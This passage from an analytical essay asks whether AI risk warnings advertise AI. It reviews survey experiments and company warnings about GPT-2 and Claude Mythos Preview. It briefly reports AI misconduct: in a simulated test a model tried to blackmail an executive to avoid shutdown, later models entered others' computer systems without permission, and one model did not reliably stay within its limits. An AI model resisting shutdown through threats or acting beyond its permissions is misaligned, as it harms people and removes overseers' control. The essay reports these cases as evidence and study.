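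None of the studies discussed here did all of this, and several measured attitudes instead. In *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI*, people who read a description of AI as social progress supported it more than people who read one of AI as a Pandora's box. But someone may oppose AI because it seems too powerful or because it seems useless, so we can't infer from people's support how capable they think it is. *Is fear productive when communicating AI x-risk?* compared three groups of Americans, each given a different article about AI risk, with a control group. All three articles included claims about capability, namely that AI seemed to be advancing rapidly and that future systems might become very powerful. But the study mainly measured whether people then thought the risks greater and whether they supported regulation.

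### What extinction headlines changed

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), two political scientists at the University of Zurich, came close to directly testing whether warnings make people think AI more capable. Their paper, *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, examined whether talk of extinction makes people care less about the harms AI does now. They ran three online experiments between February and June 2024 with 10,800 participants, 1,500 of them British and the rest American. Participants saw five headlines, with a few lines of text, about either AI as a threat to human existence, its immediate harms or its benefits, while a control group saw no headlines. To keep the style constant, Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times*.

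People who saw the extinction headlines rated AI as more capable of causing catastrophes. On a five-point scale, the rise was 0.28 in the first study and 0.25 in the third, or 6 to 7% of the scale's range. The third study also found a rise of 0.31 on a ten-point scale, but this was weaker evidence. Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and that many tests will produce some positive results by chance. After they corrected for this, chance could easily explain the 0.31 rise.

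This result is ambiguous evidence that warnings make readers think AI more capable. Participants rated how likely it was that AI "will cause or be capable of causing" each problem. They could give a higher rating because AI now seemed more powerful, or because they now expected its owners to be careless with it. After the first study, Hoes and Gilardi recognised part of the difficulty, which was that the question might mix up how likely a harm was with how bad it would be. They added separate questions about how likely each outcome was within ten years and how much it would matter if it happened, but kept the wording of the capability question.

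The wording also refers to the future, so a participant who regarded the chatbots of 2024 as toys but expected something far stronger by 2040 could give the top rating without contradiction. The experiment therefore shows that headlines about extinction make people somewhat more likely to believe that AI could cause a catastrophe, but not that they make people think better of any product on sale.

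If the headlines had made AI seem more powerful in general, people might also have thought it more capable of causing other harms. In the first study they did, by 0.18 on the five-point scale. In the third study, the rise was 0.12 and was not statistically significant after the correction, and there was no clear effect on the ten-point scale. Even a clear rise would have been hard to interpret, because the immediate harms included biased decisions, which may be a sign of a bad system, like the false accusations from Michigan's fraud detector.

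AI's benefits would make a better comparison, since companies sell AI on its benefits. A warning that led people to expect more from AI in medicine, for example, would be a good advertisement. Hoes and Gilardi asked every group to rate AI's benefits, but their article is about distraction and doesn't discuss whether the extinction headlines raised those ratings. In their second study they also measured the "perceived power of AI", which sounds even more relevant to criti-hype, but the article gives no result for it. Their data are public, so another researcher could check both.

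Another limitation is that the control group read nothing, so a difference between it and the readers of extinction headlines might come partly from reading anything at all about AI. Five headlines are also few compared with what people who follow the news have seen since 2023.

### The "Doomsday" packet

In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) recruited Americans with no background in computer science and asked for their views on AI before and after they read seven or eight pages of articles. The researchers kept the answers of 815 people who got at least seven out of nine comprehension questions right. Of these, 97 had read what the researchers called the Doomsday packet.

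The packet contained excerpts from a Center for AI Safety paper on catastrophic risks, a *New York Times* report on the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton leaving Google, and an article by Anthropic. The Center for AI Safety paper included a forecast that AI "may soon rival the immense power of nuclear weapons". Anthropic described a simulated test in which its model Claude Opus 4 found evidence of an executive's affair in company emails and tried to blackmail him into not shutting it down. A reader who accepted these claims about present and future capabilities would have had reason to think AI more capable.

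Hou and colleagues used Bayes factors to decide whether opinions had changed. A Bayes factor is how many times better the data fit one hypothesis than another, and here the two hypotheses were that the average answer had changed and that it hadn't. If someone began by thinking these equally likely, a factor of 7 in favour of no change should make them about 88% confident that the average hadn't changed. Hou and colleagues follow the usual convention that a factor below 3 is inconclusive and one above 10 is strong. The factor measures the strength of the evidence rather than the size of the change, so it can be very large even when the change is small.

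The packet clearly worsened people's view of AI's effect on society (Bayes factor about 147,000), although the average answer moved by only 0.40 on a five-point scale. It also lowered their confidence that testing can make AI systems safe (Bayes factor 37). Neither result shows whether they came to think AI more capable. Someone who learns that a model attempted blackmail may think worse of AI whether or not the plan seemed clever. And a company trying to sell AI to a hospital is unlikely to want the public to lose faith in safety tests.

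The questions closest to capability were about AI replacing people. Participants said whether AI would be as good as doctors at managing treatment in 10 to 20 years, and whether they would then prefer to have AI do it. They answered the same two questions about teachers. They also said whether AI would put human experts out of work, and whether talking to AI was or soon would be an adequate substitute for human company. With the six answers combined, the evidence favoured no change by 7 to 1.

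Reading several pages about the dangers of powerful AI didn't raise people's combined score for whether AI could replace humans. This is weaker evidence against criti-hype than it first seems, because the score mixes what people think AI will be able to do with what they want it to do. A frightened reader might decide that AI will outperform human doctors and still refuse to be treated by one, and those answers would cancel out in the average.

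The separate answers give some reason to suspect this. The share of people who thought AI would replace human experts rose by 9 percentage points after they read the packet, with a Bayes factor of 2.6 in favour of a change. The share who would prefer an AI doctor fell by about 6 points, and the share who would prefer an AI teacher fell by about 4. None of these results is conclusive, and the pattern is inconsistent, because the share who expected AI to match doctors fell by 4 points while the share who expected it to match teachers rose by 4. The packet seems to have had no large effect on what people expected AI to be able to do, but the 7-to-1 result overstates how much we know about smaller effects.

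Hou and colleagues assessed the Doomsday packet only by comparing its readers' answers before and after they read it. This is weaker than a comparison with a control group, because people may change their answers after thinking about a subject for half an hour, whatever they read. But the researchers had randomly assigned people to either this group or one of four that read neutral texts, and the averages they published allow a rough comparison.

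| Average change after reading | Doomsday packet | Neutral texts on language models | Neutral texts on recommendation systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's effect on society (five-point scale, higher is better) | −0.40 | +0.13 and +0.13 | +0.10 and +0.05 |
| Faith in safety testing (five-point scale) | −0.32 | +0.18 and +0.27 | +0.16 and +0.13 |
| Agreement that humans may lose control (five-point scale) | −0.14 | −0.29 and −0.41 | −0.75 and −0.69 |
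| Share who think AI will replace experts | +0.09 | +0.03 and +0.04 | +0.01 and −0.03 |
| Six questions on replacing people, combined | 0.00 | +0.02 and −0.01 | −0.01 and 0.00 |

Readers of the neutral texts came to think slightly better of AI and of safety testing. Taking a survey therefore didn't by itself make people gloomy, which makes those two results more convincing.

It also changes how the result on losing control looks. Hou and colleagues found that result inconclusive because agreement among Doomsday readers had fallen slightly. But the two surveys used different statements. Before reading, participants judged some fairly mild ones, such as that AI systems can influence people's opinions. Afterwards they judged harsher ones, such as that humans may be unable to turn off sufficiently advanced AI. As one would expect, agreement fell in every group, and it fell least among those who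 had read the warnings.

A machine that nobody can turn off would have to be very capable, so this is weak evidence that warnings can raise people's estimates of how capable future AI will be. Hou and colleagues didn't test the difference between the groups, and the neutral texts may have widened the gap by reassuring people. An article about how Netflix recommends films, for example, is unlikely to make readers worry about losing control of AI. The gap is much smaller when the warnings are compared with articles about language models.

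The answers on experts show a similar but smaller difference. They rose by 9 points among Doomsday readers and by 3 or 4 points among people who had read neutral texts about language models. With fewer than 100 Doomsday readers, a gap of that size might be due to chance.

### Whether calling AI a mind makes it seem more capable

Hou and colleagues included the Doomsday packet mainly to check that people's opinions could shift in a single session. They were more interested in anthropomorphic language, which attributes human abilities to a machine. Gebru, Bender and their co-authors had objected to the pause letter's use of such language.

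To test whether human-like words inflate people's idea of AI, Hou and colleagues edited six neutral articles into two versions each, keeping the facts the same. In one version, for example, nobody fully understands how language models "think and make the decisions they do", while in the other nobody fully understands "the mechanisms behind them". If the wording had this effect, readers of the two versions should have given different answers.

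Readers mostly did not come to think AI more capable. When the articles on language models and recommendation systems were analysed together, the evidence favoured no difference on 12 of the 13 outcomes, and by about 9 to 1 on the combined questions about replacing people. It was inconclusive on whether AI will be as good as human teachers. Hou and colleagues also cite a 2024 experiment, co-authored by Bender, in which anthropomorphic wording did not affect people's overall trust in an AI system.

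This counts against the critics' assumption that the wording itself does much harm, at least in one sitting. Small effects could still build up over years of reading about machines that think. Participants in the experiment also didn't have to decide whether to believe a chatbot's answer, which was the critics' main worry. Still, a warning's factual claims probably affect readers more than its choice of verbs, since a report that a model attempted blackmail is alarming even in dry technical language.

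Before reading, participants also described a picture of a person talking to a chatbot, and afterwards they described a different one. Readers of the Doomsday packet used more anthropomorphic phrases the second time, though the second picture may have prompted more of them. Hou and colleagues call the increase strong evidence, but the Bayes factor was 2.67, which is inconclusive by their own convention. Such phrases also don't show that people think a chatbot is capable, since someone can write that it "explained" something without thinking it explains well.

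### Arguments, a public talk and a date

Some researchers have asked people to estimate the probability that AI will destroy or disempower humanity. The wording of the question determines whether we can learn anything from their answers about how capable they think AI is.

AI Impacts, a small research group, ran four informal polls of about 570 Americans in total, 500 of them in one poll. In *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument*, AI Impacts asked participants how likely extinction or severe disempowerment would be, in a question that began "If humanity develops very advanced AI technology". Participants answered, read one argument that AI is dangerous, and answered again. The average answer rose by a little over one percentage point, from 24%. About 20% of participants raised their answer, 15% lowered it and 65% left it unchanged.

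The "if" makes the poll a poor test of criti-hype, because people could raise their answers without becoming more confident that such systems will arrive or more impressed by existing ones.

The poll is more useful as a caution about all research of this kind. As a control, the group presented one text as an argument that AI might threaten humanity, although it said only that AI might contribute a lot to music production. People found it the third most compelling of the eleven texts. One participant gave a different argument four out of five for being compelling, then lowered their estimate of the probability of doom from 26% to zero. Answers also depended on whether people typed a number, moved a slider or pressed a button. In the first round, where each argument came with counterarguments, 21 people lowered their estimates and only 7 raised them. AI Impacts describes the work as small and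 scrappy, but averaging may hide just as much noise in larger surveys.

Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, asked a question that does involve capability. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and co-author with Eliezer Yudkowsky of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gave a 13-minute talk on the book at Harvard in March 2026. He then spoke for about 35 minutes with Greg Kestin, who raised objections, and took questions from the audience. Before and after the event, the audience estimated the probability that future AI advances would cause extinction or severe disempowerment if companies carried on largely unimpeded.

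The average estimate rose from 50.5% to 56.9% among the 89 people who answered both surveys. Of these, 29 raised their estimates, 6 lowered them and 54 kept them the same. The talk had the most effect on newcomers. Among the 15 who had previously heard only a little about the subject, 9 raised their estimates and nobody lowered theirs. None of the 10 self-described experts raised their estimates and 2 lowered them, which may be chance.

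The typical answer rose from between 40 and 60% before the talk to between 60 and 80% afterwards. If the catastrophe requires very capable AI, such AI must be at least as likely as the catastrophe, so some listeners' new estimates implied a higher minimum probability of very capable AI than their old ones. They may not have noticed this. They may also have been just as confident in AI's future power before the talk, and changed their minds only about whether people could control such systems.

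The survey can't show that the warning caused even this much. It had no control group, and everyone in the audience had chosen to attend a talk about a book with that title. About half the audience is missing from the results. The speaker, who was one of the two researchers, had just argued for a high number, and some people may have raised their answers for that reason, although the survey was anonymous. Kestin and Soares acknowledge most of these problems. Their audience was unusual, with a starting average of 50.5%, compared with an average of 16.2% and a median of 5% among AI researchers who answered a similar question in 2023.

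A warning may also change when people expect powerful AI to arrive, which is relevant to Gary Marcus's complaint that people who announce that AGI is nearly here give the companies free publicity. UC Merced's *People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025) describes a related test that Anil Menon of the University of California, Merced, and Baobao Zhang of Syracuse University ran in March 2024. They randomly assigned 2,440 American adults to four groups. Three groups read that experts expected AI and robots capable of replacing workers in many professions, including software engineers and nurses. The date given was 2026, 2030 or 2060, depending on the group, and the control group read no date.

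The participants then estimated when AI would automate their own jobs and other people's. Those told in 2024 that machines might be able to do most jobs in two years gave much the same answers as those told it would take 36. The date they had read did not change their support for retraining or a basic income either.

The university's account is less clear about worry. It reports that shorter timelines made people slightly more anxious about losing their jobs, but also that only the group given 2060 became significantly more worried. Menon and Zhang suggest that 2060 may have sounded more believable. If they are right, a warning that exaggerates how soon AI will arrive may strike people as unbelievable instead of promoting the technology.

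Menon and Zhang's experiment is the most direct evidence among these studies against the idea that the public accepts claims about AI's coming power. But its results are about jobs, and people can check an expert's forecast about jobs against their own experience. A nurse knows how much of her shift she spends lifting, washing and reassuring patients. She has no comparable experience of a machine that might escape human control, so she may rely more on whoever warns her about it.

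### Whether extinction warnings distract from present harms

Many critics who call extinction warnings criti-hype also say the warnings distract people from the harms AI does now. The two complaints are easy to confuse, but a warning could have either effect without the other. It might convince someone that AI is nearly omnipotent and leave them just as angry about wrongful arrests caused by AI, or it might make them forget those arrests without changing their view of what AI can do.

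Hoes and Gilardi designed their experiments to test the distraction hypothesis, and their results are much clearer on this than on capability. Participants rated immediate harms, such as bias, misinformation and lost jobs, as more likely than existential ones, and thought AI more capable of causing them. Seeing headlines about extinction didn't change that order. In the second study, readers of those headlines rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 lower on a ten-point scale, a difference that was borderline significant after correction. In the larger third study, they rated it 0.11 higher, which could have been due to chance. In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes concluded that discussing long-term risks doesn't "automatically" make people less alert to present problems.

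She was right to include that word. A participant can rate every danger on a list highly, because giving one a high rating doesn't require giving another a lower one. But newspapers have limited front-page space and regulators have limited staff, so attention to one problem may take attention from another. Hoes and Gilardi also had people rank the risks, which forces a choice, but they based their conclusion about distraction on the ratings.

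Extinction may also hold the public's attention less than the critics fear, which would make it unlikely to crowd out everything else. CFG's *AI risk communication for public mobilization* tested messages on 1,063 people and found that existential risk did worse than any other theme at moving people to act.

The distraction could still happen inside institutions. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on human-like descriptions of AI, treats the Zurich result as evidence that individuals aren't distracted, but notes that it leaves open the effects on institutional agendas, research funding and regulators' attention. The review cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential plans for governing AI can make documented harms less visible. A survey of the public can't settle whether institutions have been distracted. Someone would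 have to compare what legislatures, funders and regulators worked on before and after extinction became a popular subject, and account for what else changed at the same time.

*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* points out that ChatGPT could have caused the surges in both AI investment and worry about extinction. It also questions whether more hype and investment would necessarily draw attention away from present harms, since companies worry about immediate harms that could damage their brands. It allows that some warnings could distract people, particularly very abstract ones about systems that don't exist, if the speaker also plays down existing harms.

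The same limit applies to these experiments' findings about capability. The participants were mostly ordinary Americans answering surveys, and Hou and colleagues excluded anyone who had studied computer science. The critics' strongest claims are about other people. Weiss-Blatt was thinking of investors and future employees when she explained how fear might sell AI, and Marcus was thinking of a defence secretary. An investor reading about a dangerous machine has a financial reason to ask what else it could do, and an official may imagine it in the hands of an enemy. A survey participant who reads five headlines and then rates bias and extinction from one to ten is in a very different position.

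## Warnings issued by the companies that sell the systems

Investors, officials and business customers hear many of their warnings about AI from the companies that sell it. A company that warns about its own model is itself claiming that the model is capable, whereas the critics Vinsel complained about repeated claims made by others. The company may also withhold the model, which leaves outsiders with little to test the claim on.

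Withholding a product can advertise it. A company reports that its new system can do something dangerous, such as break into computers, and lets only a few chosen organisations use it. Everyone else has to judge the system's ability from the announcement and the restriction. They may reason that a business wouldn't turn customers away without a good reason, so the system must be as powerful as the company claims. Hardly anyone can find out where it fails. If the company later puts the system on sale, buyers will already have heard that the company once considered it too powerful to offer them.

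An honest company with a dangerous system would also report the danger, limit access, and sell the system once it had safeguards. We therefore can't tell from these steps whether a company was being cautious or trying to attract interest, and have to look at what it claimed and what other people later found.

### GPT-2

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), trained to predict the next word in text from 8 million web pages. The company wrote in *Better language models and their implications* (2019) that GPT-2 could produce passages that "feel close to human quality" and stay coherent for a page or more. It feared that people would use such models to write misleading news articles, impersonate others online, fill social media with abuse and fakes, and automate spam.

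OpenAI therefore withheld the full model, the training data and the training code. It published a technical paper and a smaller version of the model, about 8% of the full size according to MIT Technology Review.

The announcement was more careful than its later reputation suggests. OpenAI admitted that GPT-2 repeated itself, changed the subject abruptly and sometimes described fires burning under water. Even on familiar subjects such as Brexit, it wrote something reasonable only about half the time, and OpenAI had chosen the published samples by hand. The company called its decision an experiment, wrote that it was "not sure that it is the right decision today", and acknowledged that other researchers could rebuild the model. It ended its discussion of the release by inviting people excited about cutting-edge language models to apply for a job. If Weiss-Blatt is right that frightening machines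 attract future employees, the warning may have helped OpenAI recruit.

OpenAI then released larger versions in May and August. By August, researchers at Cornell University had found that 72% of one group of readers judged GPT-2's articles credible, compared with 83% for real articles from the *New York Times*, although a person had picked some of the samples. OpenAI had also spoken to more than five groups that had replicated the model. Nvidia had trained a model of the same kind with over five times as many parameters.

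OpenAI published the full GPT-2 model nine months after announcing it. It was only slightly more convincing than the version before it, scoring 6.91 out of 10 for credibility, compared with 6.72. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute had shown that extremists could adapt GPT-2 to write propaganda for white supremacy or jihadism, but OpenAI had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far". It had found some discussion of using the model for spam but no actual cases.

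That finding covers the months when only the smaller versions were public, and OpenAI acknowledged that it couldn't be aware of every threat. In 2026, the columnist Parmy Olson wrote in The Straits Times' *AI’s doomsday hype highlights the dark art of marketing* that OpenAI eventually released the software and "nothing happened", except that people became more curious about what the company was building. She may be right, but it would be hard to know, because spam and fake posts aren't labelled with the model used to write them.

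OpenAI's claim about what GPT-2 could do was fairly accurate, since many readers found the model's articles credible. The evidence OpenAI collected suggests that its fears about what people would do with the model were exaggerated. A defender could say that OpenAI couldn't have known this in advance, and The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model* argued at the time that withholding the model was justified because fake media had never been so easy to make. OpenAI eventually let anyone download the model, so any benefit to the company must have come from attention and recruits, which nobody seems to have measured.

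### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic made a much bigger claim on 7 April 2026, when it announced its Claude Mythos Preview model. The company wrote in *Project Glasswing* (2026) that AI models could now "surpass all but the most skilled humans at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities". This claim is about what models can already do, so a proper test can settle it. Anthropic added that Mythos Preview had already found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser.

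It described three of them, which the software's maintainers had already fixed. One was a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that let an attacker crash a machine just by connecting to it. Another had gone unnoticed for 16 years in FFmpeg, a video program, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times. In the third case, the model combined several flaws in Linux to take complete control of a computer.

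For many flaws that were still unfixed, Anthropic published a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from a document that stays secret for now. Once Anthropic releases the document, anyone can recompute the hash and confirm that the text hasn't changed. This partly solves the problem of judging a product one can't use, because it commits the seller to details that outsiders can check later. But even a long list of real flaws doesn't show how often the model failed or raised false alarms.

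Anthropic gave access to the model to 11 launch partners, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, and to more than 40 other organisations that maintain important software. It promised them up to $100 million in free use. After that they would pay $25 for every million tokens (fragments of words) they put into the model and $125 for every million it produced. Anthropic did not plan to release the model generally, though it hoped eventually to offer models of this class to everyone.

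Journalists summed this up by reporting that Anthropic thought the model too dangerous to release. In its *System Card* (2026), the technical report on the model, Anthropic attributed the restriction largely to the model's hacking skills, added that its safety policy hadn't required the restriction, and judged that catastrophic risks remained low. Olson repeated the journalists' version, which was stronger than Anthropic's own claim, in a column that accused AI companies of exaggerating.

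### "Fear-based marketing"

On the Core Memory podcast two weeks after the announcement, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, accused his main competitor, Anthropic, of fear-based marketing, according to Neowin's *Sam Altman says Anthropic's using fear-based marketing to promote Mythos*. Shopifreaks' *Sam Altman accused Anthropic of fear-based marketing with Claude Mythos* (2026) quotes him comparing it to saying "we have built a bomb, we were about to drop it on your ..." and then offering to sell you a bomb shelter for $100 million. He also suggested that some people in the industry use safety as a reason to keep AI in the hands of a small group.

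Altman was right that Anthropic stood to earn money from protecting people against the kind of tool it had built. The comparison is a little unfair, because the $100 million was free use that Anthropic had promised to give away. But companies often give new customers a free trial, and Anthropic had already announced what it would charge afterward.

His own company was selling much the same protection. On 14 April, a week before his remark became news, OpenAI had offered GPT-5.4-Cyber, a model with fewer restrictions on security work, to users who passed the highest level of its identity checks. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) describes this as an attempt to make the tools more widely available to defenders while keeping them from criminals, so OpenAI's approach was more open than Anthropic's. In May, OpenAI gave a limited group of vetted defenders a stronger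 model, GPT-5.5-Cyber, which a source told Axios was roughly on a par with Mythos (*OpenAI makes its Mythos rival more widely available to cyber defenders*, 2026).

OpenAI's use of similar restrictions counts against the idea that Anthropic had invented the danger, though Altman could still have been right about Anthropic's motives. If OpenAI had thought that hacking by AI models was an imaginary problem, it could have won customers by releasing its own tool to everyone and accusing the competition of scaremongering. Both companies may instead have been using the same marketing trick, but it would be odd for one of them to explain it on a podcast.

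Anthropic released Fable 5, a public model of the Mythos class, in June, barely two months after announcing that it had no plans to release Mythos Preview to the public. Fable 5 came with safeguards that pass risky requests about hacking or biology to a weaker model. According to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026), it cost twice as much as the company's Opus models and was its most expensive release yet. The release doesn't show whether Anthropic's warnings were marketing. A skeptic could point out that Anthropic made Mythos Preview famous by withholding it and then charged its highest price for Fable 5. But Anthropic had written in April that it wanted to sell such models widely once it had better safeguards, so a sincere company would have done the same. The high price fits either explanation, because customers will pay more for a better model.

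### How far a seller's warning should move a listener

We should give less weight to a warning from a company that profits from it, but we shouldn't ignore it. An example with invented numbers shows how much less weight to give.

Suppose there are 1,000 new AI models, and 300 of them really have some dangerous ability. Before hearing anything else about one of these models, a listener should give it a 30% chance of having the ability. Suppose that companies issue a warning 90% of the time when the ability is real. They also issue one 60% of the time when it isn't, either because warnings attract customers or because their engineers are honestly overexcited. The listener will then hear warnings about 270 models that have the ability and 420 that don't. The chance that any one of these warnings is true is

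270 / (270 + 420) = 0.39

So the warning should raise the listener's estimate from 30% to 39%. It has a Bayes factor (see the previous section) of 1.5, because a warning is 1.5 times as likely when the ability is real as when it isn't.

Now suppose that someone with no stake in the product tests every model that came with a warning. A model that has the ability passes 80% of the time, and a model that lacks it passes 5% of the time by luck. Of the 270 real cases, 216 pass, and so do 21 of the 420 false ones. The chance that a model has the ability, given a warning and a pass, is

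216 / (216 + 21) = 0.91

| What the listener knows (invented figures) | Chance that the ability is real |
|---|---|
| Nothing about this model | 30% |
| The seller issued a warning | 39% |
| The seller issued a warning and the model passed an independent test | 91% |
| The seller issued a warning and the model failed the test | 12% |

The test accounts for nearly all of the change in the listener's estimate. A listener who learned that the model had passed but never heard the warning would still reach 87%. Arguing about a company's motives therefore helps little. Showing that the company is honest would lower the 60% figure and make its warning more informative, but we would usually learn more from even a modest test.

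The calculation assumes that the test measures the ability the company described. It also assumes that the tester doesn't share the company's mistakes, as a tester might if the company chose the tasks. Real tests seldom fully meet these conditions.

### What outsiders found when they tested Mythos

About a week after the announcement, the UK government's AI Security Institute published *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, which reports that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete a simulated attack on a company network from start to finish. The attack has 32 steps, and the institute estimates that it would take people 20 hours. Mythos Preview finished in 3 of its 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average, against 16 for the next best model, Anthropic's own Claude Opus 4.6. Mythos Preview failed to complete a second simulation, of an attack on industrial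 equipment. A month later, a newer version finished the first simulation in 6 of 10 attempts and the second in 3 of 10, according to Shah's *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (2026).

The software developer Simon Willison found Anthropic's security concerns credible on the day of the announcement, before these results came out. He later wrote in *Cybersecurity Looks Like Proof of Work Now* (2026) that the institute's findings supported the company's claims.

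The simulated networks had no defenders watching for an intruder, and setting off alarms carried no penalty for the model. The institute therefore concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended systems once it had access to the network, but that nobody could say for sure whether it would succeed against well-defended ones. This is strong evidence of a dangerous ability, but a simulation without defenders can't confirm Anthropic's comparison of the model with the most skilled humans.

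In June the research group Epoch AI collected the public evidence on Anthropic's claim. *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) assesses finding software flaws separately from exploiting them. At exploiting flaws, Mythos Preview was about 7 months ahead of the trend in earlier models, with a plausible range of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was only 2 or 3 months ahead.

The evidence on finding flaws is less clear. At 21 large organisations, the number of serious flaws on public record was 142% above the 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. In an update to *Project Glasswing*, Anthropic said that it and about 50 partners had found more than ten thousand serious flaws by late May. But the partners were also searching much harder, with up to $100 million of free use, so the higher counts don't by themselves show that Anthropic's model is better at finding flaws. Epoch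 AI also mentions a claim by the startup AISLE that even small, freely available models can recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had showcased.

The most useful check was a scan of curl, a heavily audited code library whose maintainers had reportedly already scanned it with several AI tools. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. The lead maintainer saw no evidence that it found problems "to any particular higher or more advanced degree" than earlier tools. One library can't show how well the model performs in general, and curl may have had few flaws left to find, but a seller's list of successes would omit a case like this.

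Epoch AI concluded that the model's abilities weren't just hype, and that giving everyone access would force companies to fix flaws much faster. That seems right. Anthropic had good grounds for its claim about exploiting flaws, but it also suggested a leap in finding them that outsiders haven't been able to fully confirm. On this evidence, the announcement was mostly accurate and also an effective advertisement.

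### The case that fear sells

Olson's column appeared soon after the announcement of Mythos, and she conceded that outsiders couldn't tell how much Anthropic was exaggerating without access to the model. She argues that AI leaders have talked up the dangers of their own products since the boom began, and that this has "worked brilliantly". She thinks they have changed which dangers they warn about to suit the times, from extinction in 2023 to job losses and hacking in 2026. They have also begun to offer solutions, such as Project Glasswing or OpenAI's plan for a public wealth fund. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, and OpenAI needed to recover from bad press.

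Olson explains why the method works by citing research going back to the 1940s, which found that people are more persuasive when they admit the weaknesses of their case. This fits a chief executive who volunteers that AI could "go quite wrong", as Altman told a US Senate hearing. It fits Mythos less well, because a company that calls its product too good at hacking is presenting a strength as a weakness.

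Olson's best example is the warning about jobs. In January 2026 Amodei warned that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years. The warning also promotes Anthropic's product, because an employer who believes it will think the product might soon save a lot of money in wages. As evidence that the warning is exaggerated, Olson cites a survey of 6,000 executives in which 90% of businesses reported that AI had had no effect on employment in the previous three years. The survey is evidence against claims that the losses have already happened, but Amodei was making a forecast, and the period it covered had barely begun.

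Serazio, a professor of communication, argues more broadly that an extinction warning can be "both alarmist and advertising", because the most valuable companies in history need to be selling the most powerful technology in history, or investors will ask what their money is for. He writes, "If AI can wipe out civilization, it can surely handle some work emails". He says a warning can advertise AI whether or not anyone intends it to, so his argument applies even though Coxon was sincere. He also notes that hundreds of billions of dollars of investment followed the pause letter of 2023. But investors had plenty of other reasons to spend that money, including the success of ChatGPT, and the rise in nanotechnology funding during the grey goo scare shows that such timing proves little.

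### Evidence that fear is bad for business

Some of Serazio's evidence suggests that fear does not sell AI to the public. He studied more than seventy television commercials for AI and found that they promised empowerment and efficiency, with scenes of people organising book clubs or writing letters. If fear did sell AI to the public, at least a few of the commercials would probably use it. Serazio could plausibly answer that the commercials are for consumers and the warnings are for investors, but then fear sells AI to a narrower group than the slogan suggests.

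He also calls AI "deeply unpopular", citing the Pew Research Center. People who dislike a technology may avoid products that use it and vote for politicians who promise to restrict it. AI's unpopularity doesn't show how much the warnings contributed, because people also dislike AI for other reasons, such as the jobs it may take. But in Hou and colleagues' experiment, the Doomsday packet, which included an article by Anthropic, worsened readers' opinion of AI. A seller's warning apparently can put off ordinary customers even if it impresses large ones.

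Warnings can also attract governments' attention. In June the US government was using export controls to stop Anthropic from letting foreign nationals use its models, according to Axios' *White House quiet on OpenAI's Mythos-like model* (2026). *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo* recounts that the government later allowed the company to offer Mythos 5 to about 100 companies and federal agencies, two weeks after forcing a suspension. At the government's request, OpenAI limited the first release of its GPT-5.6 models to around 20 approved organisations, but said it didn't want this to become the norm. Officials may have relied more on private briefings or their own tests than on the companies' announcements. But if the warnings did convince them that the models were powerful, the warnings left the companies with fewer customers.

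In 2026 the companies also made voluntary decisions that gave competitors time to catch up or meant forgoing revenue. In August OpenAI announced that it had paused some of the training of its latest models for two weeks, and Anthropic reported pausing its riskier training exercises for several weeks. In September OpenAI paused more training and, according to a Reuters report that cited the *Wall Street Journal*, shelved the public release of a model called GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October.

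Costly acts like these are better evidence of sincerity than words. In the invented example, companies issued false warnings 60% of the time because they lost little by doing so. Suppose that a warning meant giving up months of sales, and that only 10% of the companies without a dangerous model would still issue one. There would then be 70 false warnings instead of 420, and a listener should be 79% confident that a warning was true (270 out of 340), even without any test.

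But the real pauses don't fit the example neatly. They came after OpenAI's and Anthropic's models had got into other people's computer systems without permission, so the companies also had lawsuits, regulators and angry customers to think about, and a firm that cared only about money might have paused too. The cost of the pauses is also hard to estimate, since a two-week delay may matter little to a company that can train faster afterwards.

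The shelved release is clearest as evidence against the idea that OpenAI was using danger to sell that particular model, because customers couldn't buy it. It is weaker evidence of how capable the model was. OpenAI's internal tests had reportedly found that GPT-6.1 Astra didn't reliably stay within the limits it was given, which can happen with weak models as well as strong ones. Most manufacturers would hold back a product that didn't follow instructions, whether or not they thought it was powerful.

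## The same charge against critics of present-day AI harms

Vinsel coined "criti-hype" to describe critics, such as academics, who attack products already on the market but repeat the sellers' claims about them. Unlike a company that warns about its own model, these critics usually have nothing to sell. Many of the people who accuse extinction warners of hype also criticise existing products, so they are open to the same charge. Common fears about those products include that social media can control minds, that AI disinformation decides elections, that software can read emotions, and that AI will put most people out of work.

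### Mind control by social media

Shoshana Zuboff, an emeritus professor at Harvard Business School, described the first fear in the most detail in *The Age of Surveillance Capitalism* (2019). She argues that Google and Facebook collect far more data than they need to run their services, use it to predict what people will do, and sell the predictions to advertisers. She thinks the companies have moved from watching behaviour to shaping it, because the surest way to make a prediction come true is to push people towards it. The documentary *The Social Dilemma* (2020) dramatised a similar idea in fictional scenes where one actor plays the algorithm as three men at a control panel. They adjust a teenage boy's feed to keep him hooked while he drifts into extremist politics.

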